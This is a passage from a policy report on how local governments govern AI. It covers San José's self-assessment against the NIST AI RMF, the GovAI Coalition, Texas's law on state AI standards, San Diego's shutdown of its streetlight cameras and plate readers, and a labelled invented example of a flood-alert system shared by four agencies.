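The city also graded itself. A 3 means that staff believe a practice is in operation, which doesn't show that it has ever caught a harmful system. Another city might grade more strictly, so a neighbor with a 2.0 isn't necessarily worse governed. The scores are most useful for comparing San José's functions with each other and with the city's own results a few years later. The 1.7 is some reason to trust the scores, since a city that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to grade itself that low.

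The review gives the whole city of San José one set of grades, although the police department and the libraries may handle AI very differently. It has no grade for how the city works with other public bodies, such as Santa Clara County or the separate authority that runs the local buses. It mentions other agencies only as ones that might follow San José's example.

### Why MEASURE came last

San José attributes its low MEASURE score partly to buying most of its AI systems, because many of the subcategories concern the technical development of a model.

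This explanation is reasonable because buyers often can't see what they would need to measure. When San José asked companies about privacy and data use in their products, the companies hesitated to answer, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. Canadian cities also rely heavily on outside suppliers, and Sieber notes that such partnerships affect who controls a model and who bears its risks. *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a white paper for local government staff, treats purchased AI as a governance problem of its own and advises cities to revise how they buy it.

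But this explanation is incomplete, because a city can time how long ambulances wait at a junction without access to a vendor's training data. San José seems to accept this, since it also found that it lacked comprehensive procedures for evaluating systems already in use.

### The gaps

The city grouped its shortcomings into four areas: policy, education, feedback and evaluation. It didn't link them to individual subcategories, but each has a fairly close match in GOVERN.

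| What San José lacked | Closest match in GOVERN |
|---|---|
| A citywide policy with principles for AI and a purpose for using it | 1.2 and 1.4 |
| Formal roles and an executive sponsor | 2.1 and 2.3 |
| Regular education for department staff | 2.2 |
| A formal way to collect feedback from end users | 5.1 |
| An expectation that departments will raise concerns | 2.1 |
| Procedures for noticing drift, when a system's results change over time | 1.5 |
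| Procedures for stress tests, robustness tests and recording errors | 4.3 |
| A procedure for retiring systems | 1.7 |

A city can suffer without formal roles. London, Ontario, built a model to predict which people were at risk of chronic homelessness. According to Sieber, maintenance and oversight of the model faltered when one employee who had championed it left.

In describing its feedback gap, San José seems to use "end users" to mean mainly its own employees. It wants departments to report concerns, and its example is a form for staff who use generative AI. GOVERN 5.1 also covers residents, but the city could close the gap it described without collecting feedback from them, including pedestrians who use its junctions.

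None of the gaps concerns GOVERN 6, which covers third parties. That is surprising because San José buys most of its AI. The city may have received good grades there because of its purchasing review, but without the individual grades, outsiders can't tell whether it had a contingency plan for a vendor's failure.

### "Redundant and overwhelming"

San José used the framework as a "sanity check" on its own procedures and praised it as robust and comprehensive. But it told NIST that the framework may be "somewhat redundant and overwhelming" for many practitioners. Staff found the review tedious and often gave nearly the same grade and comment to subcategories that seemed to overlap. They suggested a shorter set for everyday use. They also found some subcategories so vague that only a very mature program could meet them.

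Some of the city's examples are less convincing than its complaint. It describes MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 as almost the same, but in version 1.0 the first covers choosing how to measure the most significant risks and the second covers evaluations involving human subjects. It describes MAP 5.1 as a long list of technical mechanisms and tests, but that subcategory covers the likelihood and size of a system's impacts. The staff may have mixed up the numbers, which would support their view that 72 subcategories are hard to tell apart.

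San José's experience is a good argument for a city profile. A profile could identify which subcategories matter most to a city that buys AI, and which the city can mostly leave to the vendor as long as it asks for evidence. It could also set target grades. San José's review resembles a current profile but has no targets, so a reader can't tell whether 2.3 for GOVERN was good enough. A city with two signal engineers would need this help more than San José, which had staff working on AI governance.

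A list that is too short could also miss problems. San José identified its gaps by going through every subcategory, and a checklist written beforehand by the same staff might have omitted drift or the retirement of old systems. A sensible compromise would be to review all 72 subcategories every few years and use a short profile in between.

### What San José had changed by 2026

The city has closed the policy gap, at least on paper. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) took effect on June 28, 2024, with the signatures of the city manager and the chief information officer. It contains eight principles and assigns responsibility for reviews, security and purchasing. It also prohibits some uses, including social scoring and fully automated decisions, made without meaningful human oversight, that substantially affect people's rights or safety. In April 2026, city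 officials approved an updated framework for managing AI and data across departments, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit*.

The 2024 policy also covers the retirement of AI systems. If a system stops producing a positive outcome, the city must stop using it unless the chief information officer makes an exception. If a sudden stop would disrupt services, the officer must approve a gradual phase-out. Staff then consider who owns the data, whether the city can move the model elsewhere, and how the change will affect services, users and residents. The policy doesn't list other agencies that depend on the system, though they could count as users.

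San José has also made progress on education. The city runs a ten-week AI course for employees, StateScoop reports, and about 1,000 staff had received training by June 2026, according to Hoodline (2026). That number comes from a local news item based on a press release from the mayor, so it deserves some caution. Employees in the program must build their tools on approved platforms and follow the city's rules on data and public records, which covers some of the training in city practices that the review called for.

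San José has only partly closed the feedback gap. Under the 2024 policy, employees who learn that AI has caused harm must report it within 24 hours to their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations. The policy doesn't require them to report a tool that is merely unreliable. Residents can comment on new technology projects at any time through a city web page, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on their comments.

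In March 2026, AFSCME Local 101, the largest union of city workers, proposed giving employees more say in how the city deploys technology. The union also wanted to prevent AI from replacing its members, so its proposals reflect more than workers' views of the feedback channels. But San José Spotlight reports that workers were worried about haphazard rollouts as well as their jobs.

Evaluation is the hardest gap to judge. In September 2025 the city published results from a pilot that uses cameras on city vehicles to detect road hazards. The system identified potholes with 97% accuracy and trash or debris with 88% (City of San José, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, 2025). Publishing these numbers is an improvement on having no procedure, but accuracy figures from one pilot don't show whether the system will work as well after a winter of heavy rain, the kind of drift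 the review identified as a concern.

### The GovAI Coalition

San José's privacy staff found that colleagues in other governments had the same difficulty with vendors, so the city organized a group. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023, and the group became the GovAI Coalition. Its first templates, published in March 2024, included an AI policy and the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe a system's training data, performance and biases.

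Refusing this information to one city is easier than refusing it to hundreds of agencies that use the same form. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies. It has also worked with a company called Pavilion on a hub for contract templates and cooperative agreements, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). According to GovAI Coalition slides, members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025.

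On April 7, 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to make the coalition an independent nonprofit. The city's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, expected the change to take about nine months, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*, so it may not be complete until early 2027. The coalition has depended on volunteers, and some foundations were reluctant to fund it while it belonged to a city. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the transition.

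Other cities seem to be reusing the shared documents. The objectives in Sacramento's AI policy closely match San José's, in places almost word for word. Toronto drew on San José's handbook and review process when it wrote its AI policy in 2025, according to Sieber. Neighboring agencies that use the same forms can easily compare their answers, which would help a city and a county that share a signal program.

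### Who decides, and when the public is involved

The GovAI Coalition's most detailed guide to decisions is its 2025 *AI Governance Handbook*, a template with blanks for an agency's name and job titles. It divides the review of an AI system into seven steps.

| Step | Who acts |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | A department asks to buy or update a system |
| 2. Risk analysis | The chief AI officer decides whether the system needs a full review |
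| 3. Assessment | The department completes an impact form, and the vendor completes the AI FactSheet |
| 4. Public engagement | The chief AI officer holds in-person outreach for some systems |
| 5. Final review | The chief AI officer and cybersecurity staff approve or reject the system |
| 6. Preparation | The agency publishes its documents and trains users |
| 7. Monitoring | The department reports on the system, usually every year |

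The chief AI officer has the most influence in this process but does not always make the final decision. The chief information officer can send a case to a council committee, and some high-risk systems may need the council's approval. An advisory group of outside experts and members of the public meets regularly, but the agency keeps the power to decide.

The coalition aligns its approach to risk with NIST's framework but notes that the framework doesn't describe exactly how to evaluate risk. The coalition's method uses two main factors, how severe the potential harm is and how hard it is for people to opt out. Likelihood, which is half of the formula in NIST's Playbook, isn't a main factor. A traffic signal would score high because nobody can opt out of it, and a device that makes ambulance delays rarer wouldn't automatically lower the signal's rating. If the level of risk is unclear, the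 handbook advises agencies to choose the higher level.

The order of the steps partly fixes GOVERN's vagueness about timing. An agency that followed them would have to open a comment form before launch. For a system with significant potential risk or particular public interest, outreach comes before approval and focuses on people who can't easily comment online because of their language or internet access.

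Even so, the public joins fairly late, at step 4. By then, the department has chosen automation and the vendor may have completed its form, so residents who would prefer another solution, such as a turning lane, are responding to a nearly finished proposal. Their comments go into the Data Usage Protocol, a document on how the agency may collect, use and share the system's data. The comments can change how a system works, but the handbook doesn't explain how much they should count when the agency decides whether to buy it.

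The handbook has no section on systems that several agencies share. The impact form includes a question about who in the agency can stop the system, which a city should settle in advance. But a county ambulance service filling out the same form could name someone else, and the handbook has no procedure for choosing between the two people. Partners appear in a question for vendors about how the agency "and its partners" can report problems. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025) also mentions partners, but only when they use AI on a department's behalf.

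The City of San José's *Data Sharing Agreement Template* (2025) comes closer. It is for a government that shares data with another government or an outside body, and its definition of a system includes algorithms. It covers authorized uses, breaches, audit rights and the destruction of data, according to a 2025 City of San José summary. A city and a county could use it for the ambulance locations that the signal program receives. The summary doesn't mention joint decisions about an AI system, so the city and county would probably have to add terms for those decisions.

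### Texas makes the framework a baseline

San José chose to use the framework, but local governments in Texas have less choice. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in effect since September 1, 2025, indirectly makes the AI RMF a baseline for them. It requires the state's Department of Information Resources to write a code of ethics that "aligns with" version 1.0 of the framework and minimum standards that are "consistent with" it. State agencies and local governments must then adopt both, so a Texas city has to follow the state's rules rather than all 72 of the framework's subcategories.

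The code applies to AI in general and must cover, among other things, human oversight, accuracy, transparency, privacy, and ways for people to seek redress. The minimum standards apply only to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which make or are a controlling factor in decisions that significantly affect someone's access to a government service. The standards must require an assessment of these systems' security risks, performance and transparency before launch and after any material change.

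Software that decides who receives a benefit would clearly qualify, but a traffic signal program probably wouldn't, because a red light isn't normally a decision about access to a service. As with Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, the stricter duties may not apply to the systems most people associate with a smart city.

Local governments must also review their use of heightened scrutiny systems and give the review to the state on request. They must post a standard notice about AI that interacts with the public or is a controlling factor in a significant decision. The law requires separate impact assessments only from state agencies and their vendors, and those assessments are confidential.

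The department's board adopted the code and standards in February 2026, according to the trade publication Industry Insider. By May it had begun certifying AI training courses.

Because the law names "AI RMF 1.0," the Texas rules could still have to match the 2023 text, including any passages NIST later removes, until the legislature amends the law. A Texas city's state duties would then be based on a different version of the framework from the one on NIST's website.

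The law mostly leaves open when cities should consult people and how agencies should share decisions. People can complain to the attorney general through a website, but the law doesn't require cities to consult residents before launching a system. It also creates an advisory board meant to help state agencies share resources. Six of the eight members represent state agencies and two are members of the public, so cities and counties have no reserved seat.

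## San Diego's street-light cameras

San Diego discovered a gap in its governance after police began using cameras that the city had bought to study traffic, whereas San José found its gaps by working through a list. San Diego switched the cameras off in 2020 and passed a law that specifies when the city must consult the public. It then installed a second set, which could read license plates, and switched those off in November 2026.

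### The first cameras

The City Council approved the project in 2016, and Voice of San Diego dates its origin to December of that year. The city planned to fit thousands of streetlights with efficient LEDs and to add sensors to many of them to collect data on weather, traffic and parking. According to In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*, the city expected the energy savings to cover the $30 million cost of its partnership with General Electric. No council member formally objected to the potential for surveillance.

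The sensor units also contained cameras and could record sound. About 3,000 lights had them, according to Vice's *Streetlight spy cameras have led to a massive privacy backlash*, while other reports give 3,200. The city's Sustainability Department had proposed the system, and the police took well over a year to realize that it included cameras, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune article *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), which campaigned against the cameras, reposted the article.

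Homicide detectives discovered the cameras in August 2018 while investigating a killing in the Gaslamp district, according to CBS 8. The police then wrote their own rules for using the footage, according to Smart Cities Dive. Most residents learned from news reports in 2019, more than two years after the council's vote, that the lights were filming them.

In January 2020, the Sustainability Department brought a council committee a draft policy on using the sensor data. The committee unanimously rejected it, according to San Diego City Council's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 5 of the San Diego Municipal Code*. Wray (2020) reported in *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation* that in September the city deactivated all the sensors until it had an ordinance to govern them.

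### What must happen before purchase or use

The council gave the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance final approval in August 2022. *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* (Wray, 2022) describes it as years in the making. Earlier that year, the council had created a Privacy Advisory Board to advise council members and the mayor.

The ordinance applies to technology that can observe or analyze identifiable people, including plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that forecasts crime. San Diego City Council's *Ordinance O-21762* (2024), which contains the amended text, sets out this order for a new technology:

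1. City staff hold at least one public meeting in every council district where they plan to use it, and accept written comments.
2. They send the privacy board an impact report and a proposed use policy. They must do this before inviting bids or working on the technology with any other body, including another part of the city.
3. The board discusses the proposal in public. It can support it, suggest changes, object or take no position. If it takes no action within 90 days, staff can go to the council anyway.
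4. The council votes before the city accepts money for the technology, acquires it, or uses it for a purpose or in a place that the approved policy doesn't describe.
5. By February 1 each year, staff report on how the city used the technology. The council can then keep the policy, change it or withdraw it.

To approve a technology, the council must find that its benefits to the community outweigh its costs, that the proposed use will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and affect those rights less.

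This makes early consultation a legal duty, whereas NIST's Playbook only advises it. Residents can comment before the city has a preferred bidder. Under the fourth step, police who wanted to use traffic cameras to investigate a killing, as happened in 2018, would now need a new vote, because solving crimes wasn't one of the system's stated purposes.

The impact report must describe the alternatives staff considered, including ones without surveillance, and the experience of other governments. It must also include all public comments and the department's responses. GOVERN does not require replies to public comments. The city must post impact reports, use policies and each technology's approval status on its website, and disclose its contracts as far as the law permits.

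Anyone the city surveils in material violation of the ordinance can also sue for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. They must first give the city 30 days to correct the problem. In an emergency, staff may use an unapproved tool, but they must report this immediately and stop when the danger has passed.

The council must consider the privacy board's advice but can reject it, and if the board misses its 90-day deadline, it may have no say.

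### Cost, delay and the amendments

San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, objected to how much work the ordinance created. Reviewing each technology took about six months and nine community meetings, according to *From the Mayor's Desk*, a column on the city's news site, Inside San Diego. The ordinance's definition was so broad that it covered body-worn cameras, key cards for airport doors, the 911 dispatch system and Google Maps.

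Cities Today reported that by 2023, staff had identified more than 300 existing technologies, none of which had completed the process. Without more time, the city would probably have had to stop using some tools it relied on every day. The San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst had earlier identified staff time as the most obvious cost. It also listed legal liability, consultants and disruption if existing tools were not approved, but acknowledged the benefits of transparency and oversight.

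In response, the council extended the grace period for existing technology in August 2023 from one year to four, until September 9, 2026. In February 2024 it also clarified the procedure and narrowed what needs review. Databases and security cameras no longer have to go through the public process, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

The mayor's concern about the backlog was reasonable. Once the board has ranked the existing technologies, the amended ordinance requires staff to submit at least one a month for review. At that minimum pace, 300 technologies would take 25 years, although the exemptions should have shortened the list. Nine meetings about key cards also seem unlikely to benefit residents.

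The number of meetings is a weaker objection. Axios reports that police typically hold one meeting at a central location and broadcast it to the other districts, where an officer takes questions. This is much cheaper than holding nine separate events, though residents at the other locations may find it harder to take part.

Some of the exemptions are more worrying than those for office equipment. The amended ordinance doesn't cover databases that other government agencies control, such as ARJIS, a regional law enforcement network. It also exempts technology used for internal investigations of city employees, and partly exempts staff assigned to federal task forces. A city can therefore review its own cameras thoroughly under such a law without reviewing its use of a shared database.

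### The second cameras and the police's case for them

On August 1, 2023, the council let police use cameras and automated license plate readers at an initial 500 locations, according to the San Diego Police Department's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight* (2023). This time, police use was the stated purpose from the start. Ubicquia supplied the cameras and Flock Safety supplied the plate-reading software under a single contract worth nearly $12 million.

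The readers recorded the plate, make, model, color and distinguishing marks, such as bumper stickers, of every vehicle in view. Police could search these records and kept them for 30 days, or longer if they needed them for an investigation.

Police Chief Scott Wahl said in October 2026 that the readers had helped in more than 900 cases, from stolen vehicles to kidnappings and murders, according to PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), another Union-Tribune repost. He also argued that the department followed the city's strict rules and kept other agencies from accessing its data.

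In November 2018, the first cameras recorded a sexual assault. Detectives used the footage to find out whether the attacker had entered a nearby store, which led to an arrest and a guilty plea, according to the City of San Diego. The footage also sometimes helped suspects. In one homicide case, prosecutors dropped the charges after deciding that the shooting was self-defense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). In another, footage helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

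These are serious benefits, but the figure of 900 doesn't show how many cases police would have solved without the readers. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025) relies on case examples and feedback from investigators, who can't easily know this either. KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) puts the cost at $2 million a year. If the chief was counting from the launch in late 2023, that comes to around $6,000 per case, which is easier to justify for a kidnapping than for a stolen car that an officer might have found anyway.

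### How agencies search each other's plate data

Plate readers become much more powerful when police departments connect their databases. The software records the plate, time and place from each photograph, and each department chooses which other agencies can search its records. An officer with access to several cities' records can enter a plate number and see where their cameras have recorded the car, without asking each city for permission.

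An agency without access can also ask one with access to run the search. A San Francisco police audit found that someone had used the Flock system on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. A city that checks only the list of agencies with access could miss searches run for other agencies.

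California law prohibits police from sharing plate data with federal, out-of-state or private agencies, Times of San Diego reports. It doesn't prohibit sharing with other California agencies, though a city can set stricter rules for its own data. The law, SB 34, took effect in January 2016, and the state's attorney general issued guidance on it in October 2023.

San Diego had two separate problems with outside access. The first began at launch. From December 29, 2023, to January 17, 2024, other California agencies could search the city's records without its authorization. They ran 12,914 searches according to Times of San Diego, or 12,960 according to sdvoice.info. Either figure is roughly 650 a day. sdvoice.info attributes the access to a setting that Flock had failed to apply properly.

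The police left these searches out of their annual report, and the privacy board found the omission. In a June 2025 memo, almost 17 months after the access ended, the San Diego Police Department (2025) told the board that no federal or out-of-state agency had been involved.

The other problem was that the police deliberately shared plate data, giving it to Homeland Security Investigations and Customs and Border Protection a total of ten times in 2024. The department said that none of these cases concerned immigration and that they involved serious crimes such as human trafficking, an assault on an officer and crimes against children. It stopped sharing data with all federal and out-of-state agencies in May 2025, after guidance from the California Department of Justice.

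The department's policy may have contributed to this. It prohibited sharing plate data with immigration agencies "for the purpose of enforcing immigration laws," as CalMatters (2023) quoted it. State law prohibited sharing the data with federal agencies for any purpose, so an officer could follow the policy and still break the law.

The ordinance helped reveal this sharing. Annual reports must name each outside body that received data, and The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) noted that the February 2025 report disclosed the transfers. The ordinance was less effective against the accidental access, because police had to know about the access and remember to report it.

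Neighboring El Cajon had the only police department in San Diego County that gave agencies outside California access to its plate data, according to state Attorney General Rob Bonta, whom KPBS (2025) cited. Its police chief said the department regularly audited its system and had always prohibited its use for immigration enforcement. Bonta sued El Cajon over alleged violations of the state's restrictions. Since 2024, his office has also written to 18 law enforcement agencies about potential violations, according to KTVU's *Uncovering a surveillance camera network along California's border*.

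El Cajon's audits could check whether a search had a permitted purpose on record, but they would have had trouble checking what an officer in another state did with the result. That is a good reason for the law to restrict who gets access as well as the purposes for which they get it.

### The votes of 2026

In June 2026 most of San Diego's council still supported the Flock contract. Opposition grew over the following months, partly because residents feared that immigration agents would use the data. In September the local foundation of the American Civil Liberties Union sued the city, arguing that the readers violated constitutional privacy rights, according to PANA's *Local ACLU Foundation sues city of San Diego* (2026), a repost of a KPBS report. The council's budget committee voted 4–0 on October 21 to end use of the readers.

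On November 12, news broke that the police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly in a relationship. The department told NBC 7 San Diego (*San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026) that it had used the readers in six administrative investigations, each based on a specific allegation of misconduct. It maintained that its policy authorized this.

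Two more council members withdrew their support, and the mayor promised not to veto a decision to end the program. The council moved its annual review from December up to November 16. It voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop the use of plate readers.

It also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras. *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026) explains that the contract didn't allow the city to separate the cameras from the readers. Cities that buy several tools together may want a contract that lets them cancel one and keep the others.

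By noon the next day, all officers had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The city kept anything police had already saved as evidence and was working with Flock to delete the rest. On November 20, Flock confirmed it had disconnected its services. San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off its mounted network of plate readers.

The annual review gave opponents a scheduled vote, which they had lacked in 2018. But the council had kept the readers in its 2025 review, after police disclosed both kinds of outside access. Public pressure and the tracking case seem to have mattered more than the reports.

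### What GOVERN would have caught

The following comparison with GOVERN is this report's own analysis, not a finding by the city or NIST, and it benefits from hindsight. San Diego couldn't have used the framework for the first cameras, which it bought six years before NIST released version 1.0. The council approved the second set six months after the release.

| GOVERN outcome | What it could have caught | What it would probably have missed |
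|---|---|---|
| 1.1: Understand and manage legal requirements | The police policy allowed some sharing that state law prohibited | A California agency that passed San Diego's data to a federal one |
| 2.1: Document who handles which risks | In 2018 the police set their own rules for using traffic cameras | A search by another agency, whose officers answer to someone else |
| 4.2: Record risks and tell others about them | Residents didn't know that the lights could film them | New risks from a use that another agency hadn't disclosed |
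| 5.1: Collect and use outside feedback | The city asked for views on a data policy years after buying the sensors | The views of people whom another city's cameras record |
| 6.1: Manage risks from third parties | Flock's faulty setting opened the records to other agencies | The agencies that ran the searches, since they supplied nothing to San Diego |

GOVERN would have worked best for the first cameras. The Sustainability Department and the police were both part of the city government, so "the organization" could have included both. Under GOVERN 2.1, the city could have named an executive to decide whether police should see the footage. If the Sustainability Department had followed GOVERN alone, the police would have been outsiders under GOVERN 5.1. Asking them in 2016 what they might do with 3,000 cameras would have been an easy way to discover the system's second use.

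GOVERN 5.1 has no deadline, so San Diego could have claimed to follow it by presenting a draft policy in 2020.

For the plate readers, GOVERN 1.1 and 6.1 look most useful. A lawyer who compared the police policy with state law should have noticed the difference, particularly after the attorney general's guidance. A policy on vendors could have required someone to test the sharing settings before launch. In *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board now advises departments to test that a vendor has applied the agreed settings and hasn't left the defaults in place.

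Neither outcome deals well with the agencies running the searches, which took data from San Diego rather than supplying it. The city could cut off their access, as it eventually did, but GOVERN has no procedure for agreeing with them beforehand on what they may search for, who checks their searches, or who tells residents about a mistake.

San Diego's vote also doesn't affect its neighbors' cameras. A San Diego resident who commutes to El Cajon still passes plate readers there, and El Cajon decides who can search the records.

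## What a profile for coordinated response would contain

A profile for coordinated response would record, before any emergency, who controls the AI system that the agencies share, who may switch it off and who is told when it fails. Agencies that respond to the same flood have to agree on such things because one may reopen a road from which another then has to rescue people. San Diego and El Cajon, by contrast, can run their plate readers without any agreement. Nobody appears to have published a profile of this kind, but existing guidance supplies some of the parts.

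### NIST's work on AI incidents

The newest guidance is NIST Internal Report 8621, on the May workshop about AI incidents. When announcing the report, NIST described two kinds of incident: cyberattacks on AI systems, and harm from an AI system's misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A camera's failure to detect a flood is an example of a malfunction.

NIST's future work includes sharing information about incidents and clarifying responsibilities. Almost four years after releasing GOVERN 2.1, NIST still considers it unclear who does what when an incident involves developers, deployers and users.

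Clearer duties for developers, deployers and users would only partly help public agencies. In a flood camera system, the vendor is the developer, the department that runs the cameras is the deployer, and the fire service, the county and the police are users. Guidance on the deployer's duties to its users wouldn't cover the duties those three users have to each other. None of the workshop speakers NIST listed came from a city, a county or an emergency service, although some of the other participants may have.

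NIST plans to start with two projects, according to the workshop slides in the agency's *AI Incident Management*. One will update NIST's advice on cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI. The other will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. A profile for coordinated response would fit best in the second project.

The profile could separate information sharing, a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. The Frontier Model Forum's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), make this distinction. Agencies in an emergency also need something faster than either, such as a phone call within minutes. According to slides from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures,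 governments use so much AI that they have their own interest in recording its failures.

In April 2025, NIST published the latest edition of its guide to cybersecurity incidents as a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2025), so there is a precedent for incident guidance in this format. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the guide's intended readers as every organization's incident response team. The guide covers only cybersecurity, so it would not apply when a camera misses a flood because its lens is dirty.

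NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers voluntary advice mainly to organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, so a city that uses flood cameras would find little in it about coordinating with neighboring cities.

### How American agencies share command

Emergency services had ways to coordinate long before they had much AI. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains the National Incident Management System, which dates from 2004 and gives agencies common terms and structures. Some agencies must use it; for example, the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) cites a federal statute and a presidential directive as the sources of that department's obligation.

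Local services handle most emergencies effectively, according to FEMA's *An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, but some need people from several jurisdictions or levels of government. A single incident commander normally sets the objectives. If several agencies or jurisdictions are involved, they can form a *unified command* instead, as FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* explains. In a flood, this would work roughly as follows:

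1. The organization with primary responsibility establishes command, either when the flood starts or when people can see it coming.
2. The main agencies each provide a commander.
3. The commanders agree on specific, measurable objectives and a plan for reaching them.
4. Everyone else reports to only one supervisor, so a driver doesn't receive conflicting orders from the fire chief and the police.
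5. If command passes to other people, they receive a briefing first.

Each agency keeps its own authority, responsibility and accountability throughout, an arrangement that has no equivalent in GOVERN. For example, the state police can help decide where rescue crews should go first without gaining any power over the fire department.

FEMA's account of unified command, last revised in 2017, doesn't mention AI. Commanders can still make decisions about an AI system during a flood, but a unified command exists only for a particular incident. Agencies have to choose a camera's settings months earlier, and a vendor could change the software between incidents.

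FEMA has begun to discuss AI elsewhere. In August, it announced a call with businesses about adopting AI (FEMA, 2026). Outside government, Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) includes guidance for emergency managers considering AI. Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) describes an initiative, to which Aspen Digital contributed, that aims to improve planning and decisions while keeping people involved.

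RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) notes that many publications describe what AI could someday do for emergency management, but almost none describe the products on sale or what it would take to adopt them. In the workshops behind *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), most emergency managers remained cautious, partly because they were concerned about bias and couldn't see how the systems reached their results.

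### An invented example: one flood system, four agencies

The agencies, numbers and profile entries in this example are invented. A city's transportation department runs cameras at 30 underpasses and low-lying streets. Software checks the images for standing water and sends an alert when it detects any.

Three other agencies use the alerts. The fire department rescues people from flooded cars. It belongs to an independent fire district with its own board, so it doesn't answer to the mayor. The county emergency office decides whether to warn the public, and the state police close the highway that runs through the city.

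The software gives each image a score, and the transportation department chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert. The department has tested two settings. The table assumes the city has 40 street floods a year.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Floods detected | 95% | 80% |
| False alarms per day | 20 | 4 |
| Floods missed per year | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms per year | 7,300 | 1,460 |
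| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 193 | 1 in 47 |

The fire department wants the system to detect at least 90% of floods, because a driver could drown in one that it misses. The transportation department accepts at most 5 false alarms a day, because it has only one person on duty to check them. The sensitive setting produces more than 5 false alarms a day, and the strict setting detects fewer than 90% of floods.

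Both agencies could fully follow GOVERN 1.3, since it refers to "the organization's risk tolerance" and each has its own. They need a joint tolerance, but they have no common superior to set one using the enterprise method in Witte's draft.

### Ways to agree on a setting

The agencies could start by identifying what they disagree about. The sensitive setting detects six more floods a year and produces 5,840 more false alarms, or about 970 per additional flood. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, that is about 81 hours of work per additional flood. The fire chief might think this is worthwhile if a family could be trapped in a car. The transportation director might agree but have nobody to do the work. One fair solution would be for the fire department to help check the extra alarms.

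Dividing the year between the two settings on a fixed schedule wouldn't work. The city would need to use the sensitive setting at least two-thirds of the time to detect 90% of floods, but no more than one-sixteenth of the time to keep false alarms to an average of 5 a day.

Using the sensitive setting only on the 22 days a year with the heaviest predicted rain might work. If at least 27 of the 40 floods happen on those days, the system should detect just over 90% of floods and average just under 5 false alarms a day. The transportation department would still face 20 false alarms on each of those 22 days, so it would have to accept an annual average instead of a daily limit. The calculation also assumes that rain doesn't cause extra false alarms, but reflections on wet roads might well cause some.

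Another option is to give each agency its own setting. The fire department would receive every alert, while the transportation department would receive only the highest-scoring ones. This is worth trying if the software allows it, but the agencies would see different maps. Transportation staff could direct traffic onto a street that the fire department's screen shows as flooded. Somebody would still have to decide which map determines road closures.

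The agencies also have to agree on what a flood is. If the transportation department counts any water that closes a lane, and the fire department counts only water deep enough to strand a car, "90% of floods" means something different to each department. Common terminology is one of the basic features of FEMA's system, and the agencies could define "flood" the way they define other emergency terms.

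The agencies would also need each other's records to check the results. Transportation staff can count false alarms by themselves, but may learn about a missed flood only from an emergency call to the fire department. Even with shared records, a year of data would give only a rough estimate of how often the system detects floods. If it detected 36 of 40, its long-run detection rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%.

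### A draft profile

The draft below covers seven GOVERN subcategories and assumes the agencies choose the forecast-based setting. CSET's template would add parts such as the intended audience and a schedule.

| GOVERN subcategory | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3: Risk tolerance | The transportation department chose the strict setting by itself. | All four agencies accept a system that detects at least 90% of floods and averages at most 5 false alarms a day over a year. They review these limits every fall. |
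| 1.6: Inventory | Only the transportation department lists the system, and its entry leaves out the other users. | The department maintains one entry that all four agencies can read. It lists the owner, users, software version, current setting and 24-hour phone numbers. |
| 2.1: Roles | Any transportation engineer can switch the system off. | The transportation department owns the system, and only its duty officer may switch it off. The officer calls the other agencies first, unless waiting would be dangerous. |
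| 2.3: Executive responsibility | The transportation director has accepted the risk on everyone's behalf. | The director is responsible for the system, and the head of each agency is responsible for how that agency uses the alerts. The four meet twice a year. |
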